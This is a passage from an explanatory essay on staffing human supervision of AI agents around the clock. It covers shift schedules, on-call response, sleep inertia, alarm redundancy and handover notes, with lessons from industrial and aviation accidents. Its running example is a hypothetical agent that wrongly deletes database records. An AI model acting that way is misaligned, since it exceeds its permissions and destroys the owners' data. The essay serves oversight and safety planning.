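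A company could make the same mistake when it schedules agent supervisors. Suppose it has a researcher watch an agent from ten at night to four in the morning every night, then expects the same researcher at a project meeting at nine. The researcher can't get seven hours of sleep between the watch and the meeting. The company has to protect time for sleep as well as keep the watch at a fixed time.

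### Drone crews and air traffic controllers

People who supervise machines from shore still get tired, even though they go home between shifts and avoid the noise and cramped bunks of a ship. The US Air Force changed the shift pattern of crews who flew Predator drones from ground stations after they reported severe fatigue. Tvaryanas and colleagues surveyed the crews again about a year later and found no significant improvement.

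US air traffic controllers have long worked the 2-2-1 schedule, which consists of two evening shifts, two day shifts and a night shift. Most shifts start earlier in the day than the one before. The schedule packs a working week into about four days and leaves a long weekend, which many controllers like, but it shortens the time between shifts, much as the 5/15 does at sea. A NASA study completed in 2012 found that controllers averaged 5.8 hours of sleep a day over the working week and 3.1 hours before a night shift. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration announced longer minimum breaks: ten hours between shifts and twelve before a night shift.

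The evidence on controllers is more informative than the evidence on drone crews. NASA tracked the controllers' sleep and found that they slept least when their shift pattern left the least time for sleep. The drone crews rated their own fatigue, which can show that fatigue remained a problem under the new shift pattern but not how well the crews could still do their jobs.

The best pattern on shore is less clear. Shattuck and Matsangas report that researchers generally favour rotating people to later shifts, from morning to evening to night, though at least one experiment gave this only partial support. Researchers disagree about permanent night shifts. Supporters argue that the body clock adjusts given enough time, while critics reply that family and social life keep it from ever adjusting fully. The critics' case seems stronger for people who supervise agents, since most of them would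 return to daytime hours on every day off. Sailors have no weekends at sea, so results from ships may make fixed night watches look better than they would be in an office.

### Fewer hours need more people

The best schedules for sleep are expensive because each person spends fewer hours on watch. For one post, dividing the length of the cycle by the hours on watch gives the number of crews, and dividing 24 by the hours on watch gives the number of handovers a day:

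| Schedule | Same times every day? | Hours on watch per person per day | Crews needed | Handovers per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/9 | Yes | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| 6/18 | Yes | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| 5/15 | No | 6 | 4 | about 5 |
| 4/8 | Yes | 8 | 3 | 6 |
| 8/16 | Yes | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| 5/10 | No | 8 | 3 | about 5 |
| 6/6 | Yes | 12 | 2 | 4 |
| 12/12 | Yes | 12 | 2 | 2 |

None of these schedules includes days off, so an employer on shore needs about five or six people for each post, more than the table suggests.

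Moving from a 6/6 to a 3/9 schedule doubles the number of qualified people needed, because each person works half as many hours. It also doubles the number of handovers, each of which takes time and may lose information. Shorter watches don't require more people if each person's total hours stay the same. A 4/8 and an 8/16 schedule both take three crews, but the 4/8 has twice as many handovers.

For most companies the 6/18 looks more practical than the 3/9. Both need four crews, but the 6/18 has half as many handovers and nobody has to come to work twice in a day. Its weakness is that six hours is far longer than the half-hour in which detection falls fastest in many laboratory tests, so the supervisor would need regular breaks.

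A team with only two qualified people has worse choices. Shattuck and Matsangas describe a Canadian study that used a computer model to predict how well submarine crews would perform on different schedules. The model predicted worse performance on the 6/6 than on a schedule of eight hours on, four off, four on and eight off. Both schedules need two crews who each work 12 hours a day, but the second gives each crew an eight-hour break for sleep. These results are predictions rather than measurements of real crews, and a 12-hour day of watchkeeping leaves little time for other work. If only two people understand an agent, they would do better to pause it for part of the night.

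### Passing the watch around the world

A company with offices in several time zones can supervise an agent around the clock without asking anyone to work at night. Suppose supervisors in San Francisco, London and Singapore each work from 8:00 to 16:30 local time. In winter these cities are exactly eight hours apart. Singapore hands over to London, London to San Francisco, and San Francisco to Singapore, with half an hour of overlap each time.

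The three offices together need almost as many people as a single site would. Each office covers 59.5 hours a week including overlaps, which takes 1.75 people at 34 productive hours per person. Each therefore needs at least two people, or six in total, and they have to cover weekends. The company must also find people in all three cities who understand the agent, which may be harder than finding six in one place.

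Clock changes also disrupt the timetable twice a year. Once San Francisco and London have both put their clocks forward, San Francisco's shift ends half an hour before Singapore's begins, while the overlap between Singapore and London grows to an hour and a half. Unless someone changes the hours, the agent runs unwatched for 30 minutes every day until the autumn.

The case for this arrangement rests more on what researchers know about the body clock than on trials comparing it with night shifts. The arrangement also depends on each office having the knowledge and authority to act alone. If the supervisor in Singapore is working late in winter and notices suspicious deletions at 5 p.m., it is 1 a.m. in San Francisco. If only the engineer there has permission to stop the agent, the company still depends on waking someone up.

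## How fast can a person on standby take control?

A person on standby can sleep through most nights, but needs time to take control after a call. In the database example, the engineer pauses the agent 34 minutes after the call at 02:31.

### Answering and logging in

Software companies have long kept engineers on standby at night, which they call being *on call*. Google's *Being On-Call*, part of the company's guidance for the engineers who keep its services running, gives typical response targets of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. Google bases the targets on how much downtime a service is allowed. A service that has to work 99.99 percent of the time can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months, so a 30-minute response would be too slow.

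The target also determines what people can do while they wait. Great Circle's *How Often Should Your Engineers Be On Call* (2018) measures response time up to the point when the engineer is logged in and working on the problem. A 30-minute target lets an engineer go out to dinner with a laptop and a mobile hotspot, but a five-minute target allows only a trip to the laundry room and back. Military alert crews face stricter limits of the same kind.

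The database engineer took 12 minutes to log in, which would miss Google's five-minute target. Some of that time went on things the engineer could have done before bed. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (Kovac, Vincent and colleagues, 2023) describes firefighters who lay out their clothes and keep their phone, wallet and keys within reach. An engineer could leave a laptop by the bed with the agent's controls open.

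People are also slower to answer a call when they have just woken. *Duration of sleep inertia* (Fischer, Elmenhorst and colleagues, 2023) reviews 70 studies of how people perform after waking. In one, people who had just woken from an hour's nap were slow to pick up a ringing phone but were back to normal when the researchers tested them again 35 minutes later.

### If the first person doesn't answer

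Many Google teams have two people on call, a primary and a secondary. In some teams the secondary gets the alerts that the primary misses, and in others the secondary handles less urgent work. Two related teams can also serve as each other's secondary, so neither needs a separate secondary rota.

Suppose that each person answers within five minutes with probability 0.9, and that the system calls the secondary only after the primary has had five minutes. The chance that neither answers is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so somebody answers within ten minutes 99 percent of the time. For n people called in turn:

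P(somebody answers within 5n minutes) = 1 − 0.1ⁿ

A third person would raise the chance of an answer within fifteen minutes to 99.9 percent. The chance of an answer in the first five minutes would still be 90 percent, and if the primary never answers, the database agent deletes 300 more records while the system waits. Calling the first two people at once would raise that five-minute chance to 99 percent, but it would also wake two people for every alert, and each might assume that the other was dealing with it.

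The 99 percent is right only if the two people's failures are *independent*, meaning that the secondary is no less likely to answer on the nights when the primary doesn't. In practice the same thing can stop both of them, since they may rely on one alerting service, phone network or company login system. An engineer interviewed by Google recalled being on call in a new office building with terrible phone coverage and Wi-Fi, when he had three minutes to get to a computer and start fixing the problem. A secondary in the same building could easily have missed the same alert. They may also be at the same party, or may both have learned to ignore the phone after a week of false alarms.

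Suppose that on 5 percent of calls something like this stops everybody from answering, and that each person still answers 90 percent of calls overall. On the remaining calls, each person then fails to answer about 5.3 percent of the time:

P(neither answers) = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053² ≈ 0.053

| Calls that nobody can answer | One person | Two in turn | Three in turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
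| 1% | 90% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| 5% | 90% | 94.7% | 95.0% |

In the bottom row, a third person adds almost nothing, and the team cannot get past 95 percent however many people it adds. It would gain more from a second way of reaching the people it already has. Google, for example, can send the same alert by email, text message, automated call and app, across several devices.

The 0.9 may also be an average that conceals a lower answer rate at night. If calls are split equally between day and night, and each person answers 98 percent by day and 82 percent at night, the average is still 90 percent. But two people called in turn at night would answer only 96.8 percent of the time, even if their missed calls were independent. A team should estimate the night rate from real or test calls made at night. The agent still needs a safe default for calls that nobody answers.

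### The ship's watch alarm

An alert tests whether a person on standby will respond, but only after something has gone wrong. Ships check the officer on watch all the time. Most merchant ships carry a *bridge navigational watch alarm system*, which works as follows under the International Maritime Organization's performance standard:

1. A countdown runs for between 3 and 12 minutes, depending on the setting.
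2. When it ends, a light comes on. The officer presses a button to show that they are awake, and the countdown starts again.
3. If nobody presses the button within 15 seconds, an alarm sounds on the bridge.
4. After another 15 seconds, an alarm sounds where the captain or a backup officer is, usually a cabin.
5. After another 90 seconds, an alarm sounds where other crew members can hear it and come to help. Larger ships can extend this delay to three minutes, which gives the backup officer time to reach the bridge.

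If the officer falls asleep just after pressing the button, a ship with a 12-minute countdown sails on for 14 minutes before the last alarm sounds. At 15 knots it covers three and a half nautical miles in that time. A three-minute countdown cuts the delay to five minutes but interrupts the officer four times as often.

The button shows that somebody on the bridge is awake enough to press it. An officer can press it without knowing what the ship ahead is doing, and the system does not help if someone has switched it off.

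A company could use the same arrangement for a person who watches an agent at night. If the watcher didn't press a button every ten minutes, the system would call the engineer on standby. The system could instead ask the watcher to type which table of records the agent is working on. This would take a few seconds longer but would also test whether they are following the work.

### The first half-hour after waking

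*Sleep inertia* is the grogginess and poor thinking people experience just after waking. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the review by Fischer and colleagues because aircraft manufacturers want to let one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flies alone. Of the 45 reviewed studies that measured how long sleep inertia lasts, 36 found that it had gone within 35 minutes. An engineer woken by the phone at 02:31 might therefore not be fully clear-headed until 03:06, a minute after pausing the agent.

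Decision making is most impaired in the first few minutes after waking. In *Effects of sleep inertia on decision making performance*, Bruck and Pisani woke people during the night and gave them decisions to make in a simulated fire emergency. In the first three minutes, people woken from deep sleep performed at 51 percent of their best, and those woken from REM sleep at 65 percent. According to Fischer and colleagues, most of the impairment had gone after 20 minutes.

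Results were worse in a harder test, in which researchers woke ten junior military reservists at three in the morning, after less than three hours of sleep, and gave them 15 minutes to plan a response to an enemy attack. Halfway through, new information forced them to change the plan. Eight of the ten failed, compared with three of ten who had slept until half past seven. Fischer and colleagues point out that the test can't separate the effects of sleep inertia, lack of sleep and the early hour, but an engineer on standby may well face all three at once.

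Most of the evidence comes from healthy volunteers in laboratories. One of the few studies of people actually on call tested hospital interns, who slept an average of about 2.2 hours on duty nights. Their reactions were slow for an hour after waking, but the researchers tested each intern only once, so they were comparing different people at different times after waking.

People are also poor judges of their own recovery. In 23 of the 30 studies that compared how alert people felt with how well they performed, the two didn't clearly match. A burst of hard cycling after a nap made people feel less sleepy but did not improve their thinking. Caffeine does help, but in one study of soldiers even caffeine gum took 6 to 12 minutes to work, during which the database agent could have deleted several hundred more records.

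In aviation, pilots have to wait after a nap before they take control. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) quotes EASA guidance that allows cockpit naps of up to 45 minutes. The pilot then gets 20 minutes to recover before taking control, followed by a briefing. Pilots who tried a similar rule in a simulator found it hard to follow, and some thought it unrealistic for a captain to sit by during a failure. An engineer who has just seen records disappear probably wouldn't wait 20 minutes either.

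A better rule would limit what the engineer does in that time. The engineer should pause the agent at once, which is simple to do, can be practised beforehand and can be undone. They should wait at least half an hour before restoring lost records or restarting the migration, because that work is complicated and a mistake could make the loss permanent. Kovac and colleagues suggest a similar 30-minute delay for work that isn't urgent, and a second check of critical tasks when people can't wait.

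*Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study of five two-pilot crews, shows why an awake colleague is valuable. In three crews, the flying pilot had to wake the other after the destination airport closed, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. These crews completed their checklist actions as quickly as the other two, whose resting pilots had been back on duty for about 40 minutes. But one of the three woken pilots judged himself unfit to act, and his colleague dealt with the fire alone. Five crews are far too few to show that sleep inertia is harmless, and the crews' speed depended on a pilot who had been awake throughout, which a lone engineer on standby does not have.

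### Seconds at the wheel

The most precise measurements of takeover time come from research on automated driving. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. In each study, researchers timed drivers from an alert or the appearance of a hazard until they braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, and averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

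Drivers who were holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer to take control. Drivers were about a second faster the second time they took over, which is a good reason to run drills. An alert that drivers could hear or feel worked better than one they could only see.

Drivers also took longer to take over when they had more time. The slowest average came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown. Zhang and colleagues explain that people with time to spare often check their mirrors and settle into a good driving position first. They conclude that designers shouldn't necessarily aim for a short takeover time, because a quick reaction often means only that the situation was urgent. In several of the studies, some drivers reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously.

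The average probably also understates how long people take. Drivers who never responded had no takeover time to include, and nearly all the experiments took place in simulators. Accidents are more likely to come from the rare driver who is asleep than from one who is a second slower than average.

Later experiments tested how well people drove after taking over. Fischer and colleagues describe simulator studies from 2020 and 2021 in which drivers slept for 15 to 20 minutes while the car drove itself. All of them took back control in time, even when they had only 15 seconds. But for the next three to five minutes they steered badly, with lane deviations of up to 0.25 metres. Drivers with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 percent deviated by 0.05 metres in the same simulator.

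*The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025) describes a similar mismatch. Drivers made more errors after waking from the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep, but their takeover times were clearly longer only after the lightest stage. Takeover time alone would have wrongly suggested that waking from the lightest stage was the most dangerous.

### Hours of work to catch up on

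A driver who looks up can see most of what matters, such as the lane, the car ahead and the speed. The database engineer needs to know which records the agent has copied and deleted over several hours, and whether the migration plan called for any deletions at this stage. No single screen shows all of this. We therefore can't estimate how long the engineer will need from a driver's three-second takeover time, even by scaling it up.

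A quick reply to the alert also doesn't show how fast someone can take control. Tapping "acknowledge" shows only that the person is awake and reachable, and a company that measures response time up to that tap leaves out most of the delay.

Nobody seems to have measured how long a person called at night takes to understand what an agent has been doing. The simulator flights offer a rough parallel. When an emergency interrupted one pilot's rest, crews found it hard to work as a team again, partly because that pilot had been out of touch with the flight for so long. The researchers gave the crews no set briefing procedure, and a good one might have helped.

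An engineer who left at 19:00 and logged in at 02:43 would need about two and a half hours to catch up at the Princeton-based team's pace of 20 minutes for each hour of agent logs. An engineer who only has to decide whether to pause the agent can skip most of the log. The fifteen minutes allowed for understanding in the database example may be about right for that decision, but it's too short for planning a repair.

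Hurrying makes misunderstandings more likely. Google warns that when an alert comes for the fourth time in a week, and an outside system caused the first three, the engineer is tempted to assume the same cause again. Suppose the check on the database had raised three false alarms during planned clean-ups. The engineer could answer the fourth alarm in thirty seconds, decide that it was another clean-up and go back to sleep. The agent would then keep deleting data, even though the company had recorded an excellent response time.

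### Standby or a watch?

Standby takes much less staff time than a continuous watch. Google's engineers spend at most a quarter of their time on call and the rest on other work, so a team at one site needs at least eight people to keep a primary and a secondary available around the clock. Together, their on-call shifts take up no more than the working time of two full-time employees, while keeping one person awake at a screen around the clock takes more than five.

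People on standby can also sleep at their usual hours if they are seldom called. Google found that an incident takes about six hours on average, including diagnosis and follow-up work, so it allows no more than two in a 12-hour shift and expects most shifts to have none. Google's *On-Call* says reliability should never come at the expense of an engineer's health. A company with many agents could easily exceed Google's limit of two incidents. If it runs 40 agents and each raises an alert once every ten nights, the person on standby gets an average of four calls a night.

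Engineers who are on call too rarely lose touch with the system and discover the gaps in their knowledge only during an incident. To prevent this, Google wants every engineer on call at least once or twice a quarter and runs practice emergencies.

A watcher who is awake has no sleep inertia and, if they have been paying attention, already knows much of what the agent has done. Kovac and colleagues list replacing standby with people who are awake as one way to eliminate sleep inertia, though its main drawback is the expense. They also suggest staggering naps so that somebody is always awake for critical tasks.

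Aviation regulators have so far been unwilling to give up the second pilot. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reports that EASA concluded researchers could not sufficiently show that one pilot is as safe as two in current cockpits. Standby usually suits an agent better than an airliner, because a supervisor can pause an agent but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air.

A person on standby also relies entirely on the alarm to learn of a fault. If the automatic checks catch 90 percent of serious faults and two people together answer 99 percent of calls, somebody responds to only 89 percent of the faults. Adding a third person raises that to just under 90 percent, even if each person misses calls independently of the others. With two people, improving the checks to catch 95 percent of serious faults raises it to 94 percent.

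Some faults are hard for a simple check to catch. A check that counts records detects when the agent deletes too many, but not when it copies every customer's address into someone else's account. The count stays the same, so the engineer on standby isn't woken. Someone watching the agent might see the fault, but might also miss it after hours of quiet logs. The company could keep someone awake while the agent copies its first few thousand records, when a person can compare them with the originals, and rely on standby once it knows the checks can catch this kind of mistake.

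## What gets lost when one supervisor hands over to another?

Suppose the database engineer watches the agent until midnight and a colleague then takes over. The colleague needs to know the state of the system, such as which tables the agent has copied, what it is doing now and which alerts are open. They also need to know the engineer's reasons and doubts, such as why the engineer paused the agent at a quarter past nine and which tables the engineer doesn't trust it to handle. And the colleague needs authority, which means a working login, permission to pause the agent, and an agreed moment when responsibility passes to them.

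Supervisors lose track of the current state when nobody records a change, or when the record is somewhere the next supervisor won't look. A good display can often supply the missing information. Reasons and doubts are easier to lose because only one person may know them, and people hesitate to write down a suspicion they can't support. The handover of authority can fail because each supervisor thinks the other is in charge, or because both give the agent instructions. A supervisor can also have formal authority but lack the means to use it.

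Wilkinson and Lardner (2013), in *Shift Handover After Buncefield*, divide a handover into the outgoing person's preparation, the exchange itself and the new shift's checks afterwards. They say preparation begins at the start of the shift, because nobody can reliably reconstruct twelve hours of events in the last ten minutes.

### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Explosions and fire destroyed it on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Most of the physical evidence sank, so Lord Cullen's public inquiry relied heavily on witnesses. Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005) and Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, summarise the sequence that the inquiry judged most likely:

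1. The platform had two pumps for condensate, a liquid made mostly of propane. Staff took pump A out of service for maintenance. Under a separate work permit, workers removed the pump's pressure relief valve and loosely fitted a metal plate over the opening.
2. The workers hadn't finished the valve job when their shift ended. Their supervisor suspended the permit until the next day and returned it to the control room without telling the operators how the job stood.
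3. At the change of shift, the operators discussed the pump but not the valve. Neither the control room log nor the maintenance log mentioned the valve.
4. At about 21:45, pump B stopped and the operators couldn't restart it. They knew that pump A was awaiting maintenance, but the work on the pump itself hadn't begun, so it seemed reasonable to use it.
5. They apparently started pump A. Condensate leaked past the plate and ignited at about 22:00. A leak of as little as 30 kilograms could have caused the first explosion.

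A careful operator could easily have missed the valve permit. The platform kept suspended permits in the safety office, filed by trade rather than location, and the pump and valve permits didn't refer to each other. The plate fitted in place of the valve was one floor above the pump and about 15 metres away, so nobody standing at the pump would have noticed it.

The company's procedure should have caught this, because it required maintenance staff and operators to inspect the site and sign off each permit together. But the operators were busy with their own handover at that hour, so maintenance staff habitually signed the permits and left them behind. Human Factors 101's *Communications* adds that the platform had no written procedure for shift handover and that the lead production operator chose what to pass on.

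The missing message accounts for the first explosion better than for the number of deaths. The crew had set the fire pumps to manual to protect divers, and nobody could reach the pumps through the smoke. Two neighbouring platforms also kept producing oil for some time, which fed the fire.

The night shift's information about pump A was correct but incomplete. A team that supervises an agent could make the same mistake by recording the agent's permissions in one place and its unresolved faults in another. The next supervisor might check the permissions, find nothing wrong and restart a job that a colleague had stopped because of a fault.

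### Buncefield

On 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in southern England, and the vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people. The British regulators' account of the causes, COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, describes a fault that many people had seen but nobody had tracked across shifts.

The tank's level gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to the top and letting it settle, and sometimes called in a contractor. The gauge then worked again, so each incident seemed to be over. Some supervisors logged the fault and others didn't, and the operations manager didn't know how often it happened. Fourteen faults in little more than three months would have been a strong reason to stop relying on the gauge.

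On the last night, events unfolded as follows:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 18:50 | Petrol begins to flow into the tank |
| 03:05 | The gauge sticks, so the alarms that depend on it can't sound |
| 05:37 | Petrol spills from the roof after a separate shut-off switch also fails |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, and the vapour explodes almost immediately |

The supervisors were also confused about which pipeline was filling which tank. Three pipelines supplied the depot, but the handover form covered only the one that the supervisors controlled themselves. It recorded the situation at the end of a shift but not what had happened during it. Supervisors tried to allow 15 minutes for the handover conversation, but that time was unpaid. The COMAH Competent Authority also blames the display, which stacked the windows for different tanks on top of one another.

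Wilkinson, who analysed the handovers for the official investigation, and Lardner report that mistaken beliefs about the pipelines and tanks had already persisted through some earlier changes of shift. The last four handovers had all come at fairly busy times, and some of the important ones involved inexperienced staff. The 12-hour shifts may have added to the problem. Two people who relieve each other share more context, but one can pass on a mistake in the evening and find in the morning that their colleague believes it too.

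Each shift also handed over responsibility for a tank that the next shift couldn't shut off from the control room. The supervisors' screen showed a red emergency stop button, but nobody had ever connected it to the valves, and several supervisors didn't know this. To stop either of the two outside pipelines, they would have had to telephone another terminal or use an alarm point on the neighbouring site.

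A better handover might not have prevented the explosion, because the gauge and the shut-off switch both failed. But a supervisor who knew the gauge's history would have had good reason to doubt it when its reading stopped rising. An incoming agent supervisor can check that the stop button works by pausing the agent for a few seconds at the start of each watch.

### Nogales

Information can also get lost when one person moves from one set of controls to another. US Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator B, a large unmanned aircraft, from a ground station in Arizona with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from one, and a border patrol agent operated the camera from the other. The same lever controlled the fuel valve on the pilot's console and adjusted how much light the camera let in on the camera console. If the pilot switched the flying controls to the camera console,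 the lever there controlled the fuel valve instead.

NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes what happened on 25 April 2006:

1. The pilot's console froze. According to FlightGlobal's *NTSB issues recommendations to FAA on operating UAVs*, this had happened 16 times in the previous four months.
2. The pilot switched control to the camera console without consulting the checklist, which told him to match the levers first. SKYbrary's *Q9, vicinity Nogales USA, 2006* reports that he said he was in a hurry, and that nobody took the second seat to help him, as the procedures required.
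3. The lever on the camera console was in its middle position, which closed the fuel valve. The engine stopped.
4. The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but didn't know why. The main display on the second console wasn't showing engine data, and the system used the same warning tone for every fault.
5. He sent the aircraft into its lost-link routine, a preset route that it flies by itself until the ground station regains contact. Without power, it sank too low for the radio link to reach it.
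6. The aircraft crashed at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

The pilot had been flying the aircraft himself, and it was clear who was in charge. He switched control to the new console before matching its settings to the old one. The lost-link routine was a safe default, but it could not restart the engine. The NTSB found that the pilot should have been able to restart it if he had quickly understood the fault. In 2004, a Coast Guard crew had restarted the engine of a similar aircraft after a similar switch cut its fuel.

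A proposal made after the crash would block any transfer of control while the levers are set differently. This would be safer than relying on a checklist, since a pilot is most likely to skip it in an emergency. A company could apply the same rule to an agent's control panels. Suppose the engineer's panel requires approval for deletions, but the colleague's panel still has an old setting that approves them automatically. The system should show the difference and block the transfer until somebody resolves it.

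### What careful control rooms do

Many organisations hand over dangerous systems every day without an accident. Patterson, Roth and colleagues (2004), in *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure*, went back to notes from earlier field studies of four kinds of control room and looked for 21 handover practices:

| Setting | Hours of observation | Typical length of the briefing |
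|---|---|---|
| Space shuttle mission control | 67 | 10 minutes |
| Canadian nuclear power plants | 177 | 10–15 minutes |
| US railway dispatch centre | 60 | 5–10 minutes |
| Toronto ambulance dispatch centre | 118 | 1–5 minutes |

Staff used 19 of the handover practices in at least one of the four settings. In all four, people briefed each other face to face, and the incoming person asked questions and looked at the current state of the system before or during the briefing. Staff postponed other actions until the briefing was over, and they finished short critical jobs before transferring responsibility. In one case at mission control, the outgoing controller kept responsibility for several extra hours because the team hadn't yet diagnosed a fault.

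The incoming person also made the transfer of authority visible by taking the seat at the desk or starting to answer the audio line. One ambulance dispatcher said it was "almost insulting" to plug in headphones before the outgoing person had handed over, because doing so signaled taking over.

Mission control was the only setting where the researchers saw people routinely pass on their team's position on possible changes of plan. For example, one outgoing controller thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be turned off during the shuttle's return to Earth, but the decision was to leave it on. Because the incoming controller knew about this disagreement, they could recommend turning the unit off, and defend that view, if anyone reconsidered the decision. A status report that gave only the decision would have left them much less prepared.

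Mission control also gave its on-call staff a 15-minute update every day, so that they could take over quickly if needed. An engineer on standby for an agent could get a similar update before going to bed. With one, the engineer in the database example would probably have spent less than a quarter of an hour trying to understand the deletions.

We can't tell from the study which practices prevent errors, because the researchers had collected their notes for other purposes and did not measure effectiveness. They never observed people repeating information back to check it or covering topics in the same order every time, both of which were part of the most prominent hospital trial of handovers.

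### The hospital trial

In 1995, surgeons in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King. Patterson and colleagues cite as one contributing factor a handover between two nurses that didn't mention that a clerk had entered the wrong leg for the operation.

Starmer, Spector and colleagues, in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested a more structured method called I-PASS. They introduced it among residents, who are doctors in training, in nine children's medicine programmes in the United States and Canada between 2011 and 2013. The Hospitalist's *Inpatient handoff program reduced errors* lists the parts that give the method its name:

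- **I**llness severity: how sick the patient is
- **P**atient summary: the patient's history and current condition
- **A**ction list: what the next doctor has to do
- **S**ituation awareness and contingency plans: what might go wrong, and what to do if it does
- **S**ynthesis by receiver: the incoming doctor restates the main points

The programme also trained residents, had senior doctors observe handovers, and ran a campaign to keep the method in use. Relias Media's *Multicenter Quality Improvement Project Resulted in a 23% Reduction in Medical Errors* (2015) reports that medical errors fell by 23 percent and preventable adverse events, injuries that better care would have avoided, fell by 30 percent. *I-PASS reduces medical errors during patient handoffs* reports no significant change in the time residents spent with patients and families or at computers. According to AHRQ PSNet, a US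 government website on patient safety, the trial established I-PASS as the gold standard for handovers.

The trial compared the same hospitals before and after the programme, so other changes over the same period may have contributed to the improvement. A hospital might have introduced better software, or residents might have been more careful because they knew researchers were counting errors. Error rates changed at most of the hospitals, so a coincidence at one of them is an unlikely explanation, but a trend that affected them all remains possible. A trial that introduced the method in randomly chosen hospitals and left the others unchanged would more reliably separate the method's effect from such trends.

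We also can't tell how much each part of the programme helped. The share of residents who reported receiving any handover training rose from 60 to 99 percent, and the share who rated their training as very good or excellent rose from 28 to 72 percent. An agent team that copies the five headings but skips the training and observation shouldn't expect the same reduction in errors.

### Errors soon after a controller takes over

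US air traffic controllers already use a structured method for handovers, the *position relief briefing*. *En Route Operational Errors* (Bailey, Pounds and Scarborough, 2008) describes its four steps. First, the incoming controller studies the radar and other displays while the outgoing controller works. The outgoing controller then gives a recorded verbal briefing on matters such as aircraft in holding patterns and agreements with other controllers. Next, the incoming controller takes responsibility. Finally, the outgoing controller stays to watch, generally for less than 30 seconds.

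Errors are still most common soon after a controller takes over. Bailey and colleagues studied 1,965 cases between 2001 and 2004 in which controllers had let aircraft get too close together. Investigators listed the relief briefing as a cause in 455 cases. In 95 of these, or 21 percent, the error came in the first ten minutes after the controller took over, more than in any later ten-minute period.

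The pattern may partly reflect how long controllers stay at their posts. Many leave within an hour, so fewer remain to make errors later. If 1,000 controllers start work and only 500 are still there an hour later, we should expect twice as many errors in the first ten minutes as in the ten minutes after that hour, even if each controller's risk of error stays the same. Bailey and colleagues couldn't correct for this because they had no data on how long controllers normally stayed in position.

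Bailey and colleagues could find a specific problem with the briefing for only 37 of the errors. In the first ten minutes, the incoming controller failed to use information from the briefing in nine cases, and the outgoing controller gave an incomplete briefing in five. In the next ten minutes, the figures were two and four. The numbers are small, and investigators didn't always complete the forms carefully, but the pattern suggests that a complete briefing isn't enough if the listener doesn't work out what it implies.

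Bailey and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. An experienced controller may glance at a familiar piece of airspace, form an impression from past shifts and never grasp the outgoing controller's plan. They could miss that the plan depends on turning one aircraft in the next ten minutes. A supervisor who has watched many database migrations could make the same mistake with an agent, particularly if the current migration has an unusual rule about deletions.

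### Fresh eyes or lost context?

A new person may also notice what the old one has stopped seeing. Someone who has watched an agent for six hours may have explained away several oddities, and each explanation makes the next oddity easier to dismiss. In 16 handovers at mission control, incoming staff asked 75 questions, eight of which were attempts to detect an error, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Such questions may not uncover a mistake, but outgoing supervisors are much less likely to ask them of themselves.

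A new supervisor doesn't necessarily bring a fresh view. At Buncefield, incoming supervisors accepted the mistaken picture because the handover gave them little to check it against. An incoming agent supervisor could look at the database before the briefing and write down what the agent seems to be doing and what it will probably do next. If the briefing doesn't match, either the newcomer lacks some context or the outgoing supervisor has missed something, and they can find out which while both are present. This takes a few minutes and seems worth trying, though it would not have helped much at Buncefield, where the display was wrong.

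Context also wears away with each retelling. Suppose that supervisors pass on their doubts only by word of mouth and that each handover preserves 95 percent of them. After n handovers, the share that survives is:

0.95ⁿ

The 6/18 schedule has four handovers a day and preserves 81 percent of the doubts, compared with eight handovers and 66 percent on the 3/9 schedule. A written note slows this loss because the eighth supervisor can read what the first one wrote. Supervisors have to remove old items to keep the note short, but they should remove an item only after recording why it no longer matters. That rule would have made it harder to forget a gauge that had stuck 14 times.

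Adding handovers just to get a fresh view therefore makes little sense. A colleague can instead spend ten minutes in the middle of a watch questioning the supervisor's explanations, while the supervisor keeps the context and the authority. Necessary handovers deserve more time when the risk is higher. Wilkinson and Lardner list several such cases, including handovers after a long absence, from an experienced person to an inexperienced one, and while a safety system is switched off.

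### A note for the next supervisor

The engineer's note at midnight might look like this:

| Heading | What the engineer writes |
|---|---|
| Goal | Copy every customer record to the new database by about 08:00. Clearing out the old database matters less and can wait. |
| State at 23:45 | The agent has copied and checked 14 of 40 tables. I took this from the database, not from the agent's summary. |
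| Permissions | The agent may copy anything. It may delete an old record only after the copy passes a check, but no software enforces this rule. |
| Actions that cannot be undone | Deletions, in part. The last backup ran at 17:30, so a restored record will lack any later changes. |
| Open alerts | At 22:30 the record count was 12 too low. I think some customers closed their accounts, but I haven't confirmed it. |
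| Earlier interventions | At 21:15 I paused the agent for four minutes because it was copying test data. I told it to ignore tables whose names begin with "tmp". |
| Doubts | Some "tmp" tables may hold real customers, and the agent may treat "ignore" as permission to delete. It hasn't reached those tables yet. |
| Conditions for stopping | Pause the agent if it deletes anything from a "tmp" table, if the count falls by more than 50 between checks, or if you can't explain a deletion within a minute. Pause first, then call Sam, who is on standby. |
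| Who is in charge | I am, until you have tested the pause control and written "I have it" in the team channel. I'll stay until 00:30. |

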